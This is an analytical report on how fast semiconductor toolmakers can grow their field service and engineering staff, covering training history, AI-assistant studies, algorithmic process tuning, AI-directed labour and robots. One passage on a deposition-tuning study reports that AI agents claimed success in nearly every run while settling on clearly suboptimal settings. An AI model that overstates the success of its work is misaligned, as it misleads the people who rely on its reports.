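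Applied Materials and Lam have less slack but shorter training, so their field service teams could just manage to grow by 30% a year. They would struggle to keep up that pace in a year of high attrition, or to reach the faster growth implied by the early reading of Applied Materials' target.

Assemblers are unlikely to limit output for long, since new ones contribute within about three months. The engineers who test and qualify finished machines could be scarcer. ASML prefers to fill that job with its own technicians who have two to three years of experience, so the internal candidates for 2028 had to join by 2025 or 2026. In 2025 it hired only about 2,600 people across the whole company. ASML can also recruit experienced people from other industries, but they would have to learn the machine first.

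Second-line experts will be the hardest to replace, but a shortage of them wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of tools that ASML, Applied Materials or Lam ship. The first effect would be slower repairs at fabs, where a stopped machine might take three days to fix instead of one.

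## How much could better training or AI assistance shorten the learning?

With AI help, new field service engineers might be ready for regular work a sixth to a third sooner. This is a rough estimate, because nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI assistant with people learning to repair machines. There is less reason to expect AI to shorten the time engineers need before they can work without help, and careless use could lengthen it. Employers cut training time by much more during the Second World War, but mostly by teaching each worker a smaller part of the job.

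### How American industry trained lens grinders

In the summer of 1940, American arms production needed 350 more qualified lens grinders, whose trade took five years or more to master. The shortage became the first assignment of Training Within Industry (TWI), a new government service that helped factories train workers. TWI's director described the case in a report to the International Labour Organization, *Training Within Industry in the United States* (Dooley, 1946).

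According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, an online retelling of Dooley's account, his team found that lens grinding consisted of 20 operations, only a few of which required precision work, but employers assumed that a grinder had to master them all. The team proposed teaching newcomers the 14 easier operations and leaving the rest to experienced grinders.

Training time in precision lens grinding fell from sixty months to less than four, according to AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, which summarises the programme's official 1945 report. Some later retellings say six weeks. The government published a bulletin about the case, *Training within industry. Precision lens grinding* (1941), while the programme was still new, so the case itself is not a later invention.

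But the two training times are for different jobs. Sixty months was the time to learn all 20 operations, while the four months presumably covered only the newcomers' share of the easier 14. The team had not found a way to teach precision grinding in four months. The sixty months may also have been set partly by custom, as apprenticeship terms often are.

Dividing the work still allowed output to grow quickly. Suppose there were 150 experienced grinders and each operation took equally long. A grinder who did everything would spend 70% of the time on the 14 easier operations. If 350 newcomers took those over, the 150 experts could spend all their time on precision work, and the whole group could make as many lenses as 500 all-round grinders. Output would more than triple within months. It could not triple again in the same way, because the experts would have no easier work left to hand over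 and new experts would still take years to train.

The War Production Board's *More Production Through Training* (1942) set the goal of bringing inexperienced workers to their highest skill "on a limited operation". It acknowledged that an apprentice could become a craftsman in three to four years, while someone who learned one job at a time might need two or three times as long (roughly six to twelve years), or longer. The bulletin also warned employers not to replace skilled workers with narrow specialists.

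Welding followed a similar pattern. According to *Employment Opportunities for Welders* (Lewis, 1945), about 200 hours of instruction, or five full-time weeks, prepared a welder for production work. The number of American welders and flame-cutters rose from 125,000 in 1940 to a wartime peak of 364,000. Some of their jobs were very repetitive, but a fully qualified welder also had to read blueprints, plan a job and set up the pieces, which took further experience. Lewis expected the narrowly trained to have the most trouble finding work after the war.

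### Teaching people how to teach

TWI also improved the teaching itself. For each operation, an experienced worker identified the few "key points" that determined whether the result was good. The instructor demonstrated the operation, explained these points, let the learner do the simple parts, and then watched the learner do the whole job.

In November 1940 the programme published these steps in a bulletin, the Office of Production Management's *How to Train Production Operators*, and expected factories to apply them unaided. Most needed more help, so TWI began to teach supervisors how to instruct, in five two-hour sessions. More than a million people had completed this course by September 1945, according to Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean*.

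Huntzinger also reproduces the programme's surveys, in which 48% of plants said in May 1943 that they had cut training time by at least a quarter. By September 1945, all of them said so. The plants reported their own results, and the share reporting a similar cut in scrap went from 53% to 20% and then to 61% in little over a year, which suggests that the surveys covered small or changing groups of plants. A 25% cut in training time is plausible, but these surveys can't establish it.

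Testing whether better mentoring shortens training would take little of a toolmaker's staff time. A ten-hour course in teaching for all of ASML's customer support engineers would use about half a per cent of their working year. If better mentoring shortened training on EUV machines by a quarter, from 18 months to 13.5, the growth rate in the earlier model would rise from 8% to about 12% a year. Toolmakers may already teach some of their mentors this way, in which case the gain would be smaller.

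Toolmakers already divide up the work, as ASML's installation specialities and Applied Materials' narrow certificates show. A factory that builds many identical modules can divide it further because the same steps recur every day. This wouldn't work for a small night crew in a fab, where whoever is on duty has to deal with whatever fails, and an engineer who could only change pumps would be idle most nights.

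### Simulators, headsets and selected lessons

Applied Materials trains field staff on simulators of its tools' control screens, which it first built to test software. Running a simulator costs 1,000 to 10,000 times less than running a live tool, Israel Ne'eman told Training magazine. Every trainee can have one and repeat a procedure as often as needed, which largely removes the shortage of practice tools for skills that can be taught on a screen.

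Ne'eman also said students had moved from simulators to live tools without extra lessons, because the simulator reproduces the whole interface, including warnings and faults. The magazine gives no numbers for this. The claim is plausible for operating the tool, but trainees can't learn how a badly seated seal feels from a control screen. Applied Materials also uses haptic devices, which imitate the sense of touch, but has not published results for them.

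Lowering the cost of practice doesn't reduce the time it takes. Under Applied Materials' planning rule, only 10% of learning comes from formal training. If time is split roughly the same way, halving the length of every course would shorten the whole process by just 5%. Simulators could save much more if they replaced experience that engineers now have to wait for on the job.

Toolmakers have published even less about headsets. Augmented reality (AR) lays instructions over the trainee's view of a real machine, while virtual reality (VR) shows a simulated one. Applied Materials uses both at its Tampines campus for technician training and precision maintenance. KLA combines AR with classroom teaching in Taiwan and South Korea. Neither company has said how much time this saves.

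Applied Materials also uses AI to select lessons. An employee chooses a skill, takes an initial assessment and receives material meant to bring them to the next level. This could save time by letting employees skip what they already know, which should help an experienced engineer moving to a new tool more than a novice.

The company reports one measured result besides the cut in time to proficiency from 200 to 190 days. Its programme for improving engineers' skills reduced corrective maintenance by more than 100,000 hours, according to Training magazine. That is about a year's work for 55 full-time people, or about 11 hours for each of more than 9,000 engineers. Newer tools or better spare parts could account for part of the reduction. Neither result shows how much simulators, headsets or AI-selected lessons contributed.

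### Experiments with AI assistants

The best evidence that AI helps beginners perform well sooner comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents at a business software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, to different agents at different times. The assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

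With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced solved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Newer agents also became less likely to leave, which would help a growing toolmaker too.

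The agents also seem to have learned from the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when it failed, agents still worked faster than they had before the company introduced it, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. But the study's main result, that agents with two months' experience matched others with six, measures their performance while they were using the assistant.

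*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested learning directly by giving 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, followed by a quiz without AI. During the tasks, a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or the complete answer. That group scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some of its members spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

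The developers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the developers into six patterns of use. In three patterns, people asked for explanations, raised only conceptual questions, or generated an answer and then made sure they understood it. Group averages on the quiz ranged from 65% to 86% for these patterns, compared with 24% to 39% for the three in which people handed over the writing or the debugging. These averages are very uncertain because the six groups had only 26 people in total, and careful learners may have chosen better ways to use AI.

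Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so the finding goes against its commercial interest, which makes bias in favour of the result less likely.

The two studies are compatible because their participants worked under different conditions. The support agents saw suggestions for the same kinds of problem for months and had to judge each one before sending it, while the programmers had half an hour and were told to work as fast as they could. A field service engineer could be in either position, depending on whether there is time to think about the AI's suggestion.

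Other trials also point in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several that tested people again after taking the AI away:

| Trial | Participants | While using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor that gave answers | About 1,000 school students in the whole trial | 48% better on practice problems | 17% lower exam scores |
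| Bastani and colleagues, tutor that gave hints | Same trial | 127% better on practice problems | No detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Better | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Not given in the review | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Barcaui | 120 | Not given in the review | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |

Bastani's comparison of two tutors is the most useful for someone designing a training tool, because both tutors used the same AI model. The version that withheld the solution avoided most or all of the harm. But withholding too much can also fail. In another trial that Fan describes, students who received only reflective questions were much less likely to revise their work than those who received direct advice.

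AI may teach best when the learner does the work and the AI comments on it. Fan cites a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation. Responding with empathy is a very different skill from aligning a wafer stage, but a good mentor teaches in a similar way.

Performance with AI can also mislead training managers about what trainees can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 11% fewer items a minute without it than people who had not, though weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less education,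 but the gap was still there in a later exercise without AI.

### Trials closer to manual work

Mechanics already photograph faulty parts and ask an AI for the likely cause, according to PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time*. It is unknown whether this helps them learn. The economist Christopher Stanton suggests in ServiceMag's *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades* that AI could give first-year technicians the right material just before each task, though he calls the idea speculative.

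The closest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete a series of hands-on tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, the other half could use only the internet, and nobody taught either group how to do the work.

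About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of the other group. There were only nine successes in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did get further on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On growing cells, the task where most people succeeded, 69% of the AI group managed it compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

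Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to hold something. The AI group also became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping. Today's models are much better than those of mid-2025 and would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held these people back, but they still couldn't make anyone's hands steadier.

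One experiment suggests that expertise matters a lot in hardware repair. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), experts and novices tried to act on a robot's requests for help. Experts did better overall, but the gap was by far the largest in hardware repair, where their odds of success were about 13 times those of novices. If a novice had an even chance of completing a repair, an expert's chance would be about 93%. The experiment can't separate the effect of manual skill from that of knowing the hardware, but the robot's requests for help clearly didn't replace having both.

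AI does better at looking things up. *Empowering Medical Equipment Sustainability in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes an assistant for technicians who repair hospital equipment, a job much like field service. In the developers' own tests, every error code it matched was correct, and its troubleshooting advice was accurate 80% of the time. A beginner might follow the wrong answers, most of which an experienced technician would probably notice. The developers have not tested whether technicians learn faster with it.

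### What carries over to tool repair

Much of a new engineer's difficulty is finding the right information. When a tool stops and displays an alarm, the procedure that applies is somewhere in thousands of pages of manuals and old service reports. An AI assistant can find it in seconds, translate it and explain unfamiliar terms, even at night, without the engineer having to call second-line support. The support agents' assistant helped them in a similar way, and there is little reason to think this would work less well for tools.

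In a customer chat, an AI's suggested reply is almost the whole job, but an engineer in a fab still has to reach a part without damaging the ones around it, tighten it correctly and notice when something looks wrong. A current AI model can suggest causes for an unfamiliar fault from drawings and sensor data, even if no old report contains the answer. But it can only use what the sensors record and what the engineer thinks to mention, and a beginner doesn't yet know which details matter.

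To estimate how much time this could save, suppose AI helps trainees learn what to do three times as fast, in line with the customer support result of two months instead of six, but doesn't speed up the rest of their learning.

| Share of learning time that AI speeds up | 190 days becomes | 18 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 158 days | 15 months |
| Half | 127 days | 12 months |

The estimate of a sixth to a third comes from this calculation. The shares are guesses, and the factor of three comes from another occupation. A toolmaker could improve these numbers by recording how much time new engineers spend searching and diagnosing, and how much they spend working on the machine. The structure of the calculation is more reliable than its numbers. If half of the learning is manual, even a perfect assistant can't cut the total by more than half.

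The shorter times are also for engineers who still have AI available, so they don't show how well the same people would manage without it.

### Learning about rare faults

AI's clearest advantage is with faults that one engineer rarely sees. If a fault occurs on each tool once every four years, an engineer who covers five tools sees it about every ten months. An AI with the repair records of 200 tools can draw on about 50 new cases a year.

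If five people share the shifts, each is on duty for this fault only once in four years. A tool also has more than one rare fault. With 20 kinds, all equally rare, the five tools would suffer 25 rare faults a year, and each engineer would deal with about five. If the faults occur at random, the share of the 20 kinds that an engineer has met after t years on duty is:

1 − e^(−t/4)

An engineer has encountered 22% of these failures after one year, 71% after five and 92% after ten. Talent and hard work don't change these percentages, because the engineer has to wait for the machines to fail.

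However, not all fifty records will be useful. A tired engineer may have replaced three parts at once and written only that the tool was running again. If just one report in five identifies the true cause, the AI still has ten useful cases a year, 40 times as many as one engineer meets on shift.

Someone also needs permission to combine the records. Data from inside fabs are proprietary, which is a bigger obstacle than differences in format, since ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all use the same standard for sending alarms and machine data to a fab's computers, according to *SemiFA* (2026). A toolmaker has its own service reports from many customers, but a customer may refuse to share the measurements that would explain a fault. An assistant limited to one fab with 20 tools would get only five examples of the fault a year.

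The advantage also shrinks for new machines. With only ten machines of a model in use, each kind of fault would occur two or three times a year worldwide. In customer support, too, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, and the assistant sometimes offered no suggestion when it had too few examples to learn from. An AI assistant would therefore have the fewest cases to learn from on ASML's High-NA machines, with which people also have the least experience.

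Engineers could train on old cases as well as look up answers in them. If each of the 20 rare faults took half a day to work through on a simulator, a beginner could see them all in ten working days, compared with only 18 of them in ten years on shift. Ne'eman told Training magazine that Applied Materials can already add data from past events to its simulators so that students can practise checking a tool's process results. Extending this to rare faults may be the best chance of shortening the slowest part of an engineer's training.

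Nobody has published evidence that practising fault-finding in a simulator works. Trainees in a simulator know that there is a fault to find and that somebody has already found it, and they can't pull on a cable to discover that it is loose. Still, an engineer who has worked through a fault on a screen should be more likely to recognise it than one who has never heard of it.

### Performing sooner or learning more

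An AI assistant can get an engineer onto the night shift sooner but delay when the engineer can work without it. A toolmaker short of people in 2027 might gladly accept this. Engineers already rely on torque wrenches and manuals every day, and nobody objects to that.

Unaided skill matters most when the AI is wrong or unavailable. An engineer who can't judge the AI's diagnosis may replace the wrong part and keep the machine out of production for longer. A fab may forbid photographs or outside connections to protect its secrets, which can prevent engineers from using the AI. Toolmakers also need people who understand the machine well enough to staff second-line support and teach beginners.

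The last of these could slow a workforce's growth. Suppose AI lets a novice on EUV machines cover a shift after 12 months instead of 18, but increases the time they need to learn to work independently without it from 18 months to 21. If only engineers who can work without AI can teach, growth in the earlier model falls from 8% to 6% a year. If engineers who depend on AI teach just as well, growth rises to about 14%. I know of no study that has tested which assumption is closer to the truth.

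Toolmakers can vary how much help an AI assistant gives depending on the situation. When a customer's machine is down, the assistant should give its best answer immediately. On a training tool or a simulator, it can offer hints and withhold the solution until the learner has tried. Even during a real repair, an engineer waiting for a chamber to return to normal pressure could write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would take a minute or two and leave a record of what the engineer can work out alone.

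Without such a record, a company may not notice that its engineers are learning less. If new engineers at Applied Materials start using an AI assistant, their repairs should become faster and more accurate. The company measures time to proficiency from repair records, so that figure should fall whether or not the engineers have learned more. To check what they have learned, the company could stage a fault on a training tool, ask new engineers to find it without AI, and compare their results with those of engineers who trained before the company introduced the assistant.

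## What would change if AI did the learners' work?

If AI did the work that toolmakers now train people for, a company could expand its skilled workforce as fast as it could hire, even if its current skilled staff had no time to teach. The number of engineers working on EUV machines might grow by more than 30% a year, up from about 8%. AI is closest to doing this in desk work, such as tuning a process or redesigning a part, though most of the evidence comes from simulations. There is little evidence on whether AI can direct novices through a tool repair, and robots in fabs still do only inspections and a few maintenance tasks.

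### Learning once and copying the result

An engineer who repairs a tool needs to know what to do, such as which valve to suspect, and needs the manual skill to do it, such as replacing the valve without scratching the surface it seals against. An AI model can provide the knowledge without having a body, but the manual work requires a person's hands or a robot's.

Better teaching shortens training, but every recruit still has to go through it. At 18 months each, training 1,000 novices on EUV machines takes 1,500 person-years. If AI help cut that by a third, it would still take 1,000 person-years, and so would training the next 1,000 recruits. If 5% of the first 1,000 engineers left each year, training their replacements would take another 75 person-years annually at the current 18 months each.

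Once a model can do the work, a toolmaker can run another copy for the cost of the computing. The learning may be slow and expensive, but the company pays for it only once, although a new tool still requires new learning. The disadvantage is that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, such as misreading a sensor, while engineers who learned from different mentors tend to make different ones.

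### Lam's contest between engineers and algorithms

Second-line experts, process engineers and design engineers do most of the desk work in toolmaking. To test how well algorithms could do some of it, Lam Research turned process development into a game. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes how people and algorithms competed to find, at the lowest cost, a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on the cost of real tests. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

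Three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience played against three juniors with less than a year. All had doctorates. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best senior reached the target for $105,000. The engineers improved their recipes quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Kanarik and colleagues ran each of three algorithms 100 times, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped the others at $105,000, except for one that they let finish at a cost of $739,000.

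They then let the best engineer start and an algorithm finish. The engineer handed over the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. If the handover came too early, the combination usually cost more than the engineer alone. With the handover at the best moment, the strongest algorithm brought the median total cost down to $52,000, the cheapest result in the contest. Waiting longer raised the cost again, because the engineer's extra experiments cost more than they saved.

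The narrower range was valuable in itself. The researchers estimated that random guessing within it would have beaten the engineer about 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm working without human help. The algorithms mainly lacked guidance on where to search. They were also at a disadvantage because they didn't use the pictures and submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers usually submitted four together, at $1,250 each.

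The halved cost may not carry over to other work, since it comes from one simulated process and one very good engineer. The contest also counted only the cost of experiments, not hours of labour, although the engineer had nothing more to do after the handover. In a 2023 press release, republished as *AI for IC process technology development*, Lam said it was building the lessons into its development work. The game can also be used to compare the value of experience with that of education, and to test whether training works, according to a Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS, 2024).

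### Newer systems for process tuning and design

The algorithms in Lam's contest started with no information about etching. A language model is trained on text that includes textbooks on the subject, so it could supply some of the judgement that only the engineers had in 2023. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model directs the search and Bayesian optimisation handles the statistics.

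In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve recipes for lithography masks. Printing distorts very small shapes, so engineers alter the mask to compensate. The model read process manuals, proposed a change, tested it in commercial simulation software and recorded what it had learned. Within ten trials it cut the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on one type of chip layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. Bayesian optimisation reached only 17.9 and 21.8, partly because it could adjust existing settings but not write new rules.

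Much of the gain on the first layer seems to have come from the manuals and software tools that Li and colleagues built around the model. Simpler AI agents, with the same number of trials, didn't get their errors below 16.5 nanometres on that layer. When the researchers stopped their system from using earlier trials, its errors ended at 8.1 and 16.1 nanometres, so the recorded lessons helped too. A company could give such lessons to every copy of a model. But each test started with no lessons, so the main results don't show how much experience with one chip pattern helps with the next.

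AI agents can also stop too soon. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, had agents tune a simulated process that deposits a film in very thin layers. The agents chose how long to let in each of two gases. Those based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 reported success in all but one run of the main tests. But when the process was slow and the first guess was poor, the GPT-5 agent settled on times that gave, on average, only 86% of the full growth per cycle. Current models are much stronger than these two, but a real etch process has far more than two settings.

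*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed with a Lam researcher, that met the target ranges from Lam's contest in five trials, compared with 84 for a senior engineer. The comparison is not fair, because the system had practised beforehand on an emulator, a model trained to imitate the machine. It was also solving a different problem, since its simulated process came from artificial data instead of Lam's simulator. The most direct test of whether a human still needs to go first would be to rerun Lam's original contest with a current language model, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

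*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) tested language models on a task that design engineers do, using parts with more than a thousand dimensions and other design parameters. The strongest conventional method, Bayesian optimisation, achieved a median improvement of 10.2%. One language model, Kimi, beat that median in at least two of its three sessions, and three others did so once each. The models also got better at predicting the effect of a change as they read more simulation results. Taking charge of a module is a much bigger job than redesigning one part, since a change to a module may affect other teams' parts.

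Lam also uses AI for diagnosis. Its *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes how a simulated memory chip and machine learning can find systematic failures with fewer test wafers. This helps explain why chips fail, but someone may still have to find the tool fault that caused the failure.

Physical experiments would still be slow with AI, so it could save more time by choosing better experiments, and therefore needing fewer, than by planning them faster. Suppose an engineer needs 21 batches of wafers, each of which takes half a day to plan and two days to run and measure. The work takes about 52 days. An AI that planned instantly would reduce this to 42 days, and one that also needed only half as many batches would finish in 21.

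Lam is preparing to run more experiments. It runs over a million a year and plans to spend more than $3 billion over five years to raise its capacity by over 50%, according to Evertiq's *Lam Research to invest more than $3 billion* (2026). At the contest's price of $1,000 each, a million experiments would cost $1 billion. AI could increase the demand for wafers by proposing more ideas worth testing.

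### AI that directs workers step by step

AI could also direct people with only a few weeks of training. This would suit assemblers, installation engineers and the field service engineers who do scheduled maintenance and common repairs.

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI-directed human labour will be the first stage of very rapid industrial growth, before robots take over the physical work. People already have capable hands, and AI that outperformed them at thinking could supply the expertise and planning. The essay estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years.

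In a fab, a recruit might wear a headset with a camera. The AI would point to the next bolt, read the torque from a connected wrench and check a photograph before letting the recruit continue. The recruit would need to handle parts safely and follow instructions exactly, but would not have to know why the machine had stopped.

A tenfold increase is hard to imagine for a toolmaker, because workers can't assemble parts they don't have. ASML could employ ten times as many installers and still have to wait for Zeiss's optics. Zeiss and the builders of fabs could use AI-directed workers too, which would help where they lack skilled people. But suppliers would also have to order machines and put up buildings, which takes time even with perfect instructions.

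The evidence on manual work is also discouraging so far. In the biology laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than novices without it. In the other experiment, experts far outperformed novices when a robot asked for help with a hardware repair. Neither experiment tested an AI that watched every step through a camera, so both are weak evidence about a purpose-built system.

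An experiment with real deposition equipment had a more encouraging result. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers extracted a simple rule from an automated search for good settings. A person who followed the rule without any algorithm nearly matched the search's best result after 58 runs. So a person can use knowledge that an automated search has discovered. But the hard part here was choosing the settings, and a repair adds the difficulty of working inside the machine.

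Long procedures also require very reliable work. Suppose an installation has 500 steps and a recruit does each one correctly 99.9% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.999^500, or 61%. If the AI's checks caught nine out of ten errors, the chance would rise to 95%. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and every error is equally easy to see, but a badly seated seal can look perfect until the air is pumped out of the chamber.

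AI-directed workers would therefore be most useful where the system can check each step immediately and mistakes are cheap to undo. Much factory assembly and some scheduled maintenance fit this description. Work on a wafer stage or a mirror probably fits it least.

### Robots that do the handwork

Robots could also remove the need for people trained to do the manual work. Lam already sells Dextro, a mobile robot arm that cleans etch chambers and replaces worn parts. A human operator controls it (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*), so for now it changes what a technician has to learn. Fabs can move it from tool to tool because a separate robot for each tool would not pay for itself, according to The Robot Report.

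Chipmakers are interested in robots too. Samsung has set up a team to develop and deploy them in its fabs, and their first target is likely to be preventive maintenance (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are also working on a common charging standard for robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). This suggests that they expect to use robots from several manufacturers, since a common standard would otherwise not be worth the effort.

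GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in its fabs in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). The company has more experience with Spot, a four-legged robot. Two Spots in Singapore have completed more than 90,000 inspections since April on the floors below the cleanroom, with a mission success rate of 99%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026). That is a good record for inspection, where a robot can retake a missed reading, but a 1% failure rate would be much harder to accept for work inside a machine.

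Neither GlobalFoundries nor Atlas's maker, Boston Dynamics, has published a list of tasks for Atlas. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt humanoids will bring the promised efficiency to car factories. A car factory repeats the same movements far more often than a repair team does.

Applied Materials eventually wants maintenance to be semi-autonomous. Its vice president Chris Allan told Training magazine that AI and related systems could save tens of millions of dollars a year across more than 9,000 service engineers. A saving of $50 million would be about $5,600 per engineer, a small part of the cost of employing one. When the company made this estimate, around early 2025, it apparently expected these systems to make its engineers more efficient, not to replace them.

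A toolmaker can copy a robot's skill as easily as any other software, but each copy needs a robot to run on. A fab may need only a few robots for scheduled work. If every tool needed a half-day cleaning once a month, one robot working around the clock could clean up to 60 tools, and a fab with 200 tools would need four robots. Teaching the robot hundreds of other jobs, on machines designed for a person to reach inside, will probably take much longer. Toolmakers can design new models for robots to service, but fabs will keep the old ones running for many years.

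### The growth model with AI

The table below reruns the earlier growth model, again with 5% attrition.

| Case | Training time | Learners per 100 skilled workers | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV engineers today | 18 months | 20 | 8% |
| AI does half of the mentoring | 18 months | 40 | 22% |
| AI directs workers after brief training | 1 month | 20 | 235% |
| AI does all of the mentoring | Any | No limit set by mentors | Depends on hiring |

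Correcting the 235% for larger recent intakes lowers it to about 214%, which still doubles the workforce roughly every four months. At that rate, ASML's 9,500 customer support engineers would become about 80,000 within a year, more than ASML could hire or find machines for. The 235% is therefore not a forecast, but if training took one month, teaching would no longer limit how fast the workforce could grow.

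If training were instant, hiring would limit how fast a team could grow. Lam's workforce was growing at an annual rate of about 38% this autumn, which is fast for a large toolmaker. If that is close to the fastest a company can grow, instant training would more than quadruple the growth rate of an EUV team. It would make much less difference to Applied Materials' field service engineers, whose 190 days of training already allow growth of about 33% a year.

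If AI did all of the mentoring, a workforce with long training could eventually grow as fast as one with short training, but it would need to have many more learners at any one time. At 30% growth, it would need about 66 learners for every 100 skilled workers if training took 18 months, and only three if it took one month. All 66 would need wages and machines to practise on, so a toolmaker could run out of training machines even if its AI mentors were excellent.

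### Why the first new plant would open no sooner

Growing the workforce faster may not increase output, especially at first. Suppose a plant takes 15 months to build, about as long as Lam needed in Penang, and the company trains its staff during construction.

| Training time | When training starts | When the plant has trained staff | Time to train an extra shift later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 14 | Month 15 | 1 month |
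| 6 months | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| 18 months | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 months |

Assemblers who need six months of training are ready on the day the plant opens, so instant training would not make it open sooner. For a role that takes 18 months to learn, instant training would save three months. It would also save wages. If 200 recruits cost $100,000 each a year, 18 months of training costs $30 million, compared with less than $2 million for one month. But $30 million is less than a tenth of the price of one of ASML's most advanced EUV machines, so a toolmaker with full order books would probably start training early instead.

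This works because one plant is small compared with the company. Suppose a toolmaker has 2,000 skilled workers and the new plant needs 200 more. With 18 months of training and 5% annual attrition, the company also needs about 150 learners to replace people who leave. That makes 350 learners in total, and under the model's assumptions its skilled workers can teach 400.

If the company tried to grow 30% a year by adding plants, it would soon run out of mentors. After five years, its skilled workforce would be about 1.5 times its original size at 8% annual growth and 3.7 times at 30%, so the faster-growing workforce would be about two and a half times as large. Output could differ by a similar factor if buildings, parts and orders kept up. Cleanrooms and parts currently limit tool output more than trained labour does, so AI that only replaced training would add little output in the first year.

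Shorter training also lets a company wait longer before deciding how many people to hire. When training takes 18 months, a manager has to guess how many people a plant will need while its foundations are still being built. If orders then exceed the forecast, adding a night shift takes another 18 months. If training took one month, the company could wait for the orders and then hire.

### New tools, private data and costly mistakes

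An AI could learn about new tools, such as ASML's High-NA machines, even with few repair records. It could study the design files and factory test results, and practise on simulated faults. Many parts of a new model also resemble those in older machines. After the first real failure, every copy of the AI could learn from it the next day, while human engineers might wait for a colleague to write a report and then find time to read it. If a fault came from a part unlike any in older machines, the people who designed it would still be needed.

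Fabs also guard their data. A toolmaker could install a copy of the model inside the fab, with no outside connection. The copy could learn from the fab's records, but what it learned would stay there, so the toolmaker would pay for some of the learning once per customer instead of once overall. For EUV machines, which only a few chipmakers buy, that is still far cheaper than training thousands of engineers. It works less well for a small fab with few machines and few past failures to learn from. Customers might agree to share data about the tool while keeping their recipes secret, but the two can be hard to separate when a recipe causes the fault.

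Mistakes on a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars are expensive, and so is waiting for an expert. Suppose that a stopped machine costs 1,000 euros a minute and the right engineer is four hours away, so the wait costs 240,000 euros. A lost day costs 1.44 million euros. If an AI could guide the person on duty immediately, the fab could accept an increase of up to about 17 percentage points in the risk of losing an additional day. If an equally good expert were already in the room, there would be no wait to avoid and no reason to accept any extra risk.

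That calculation assumes that a mistake causes a one-day delay. Damage to the optics could stop the machine for weeks, so a sensible system would let the AI act freely only where its mistakes would do little harm. It could read logs, order parts and direct the replacement of an accessible circuit board, but it would have to ask an expert before anyone opened the optics. Because copies of the AI could share a weakness, a toolmaker could release a new version to a few fabs first, to keep the same mistake from stopping a hundred machines in one night.

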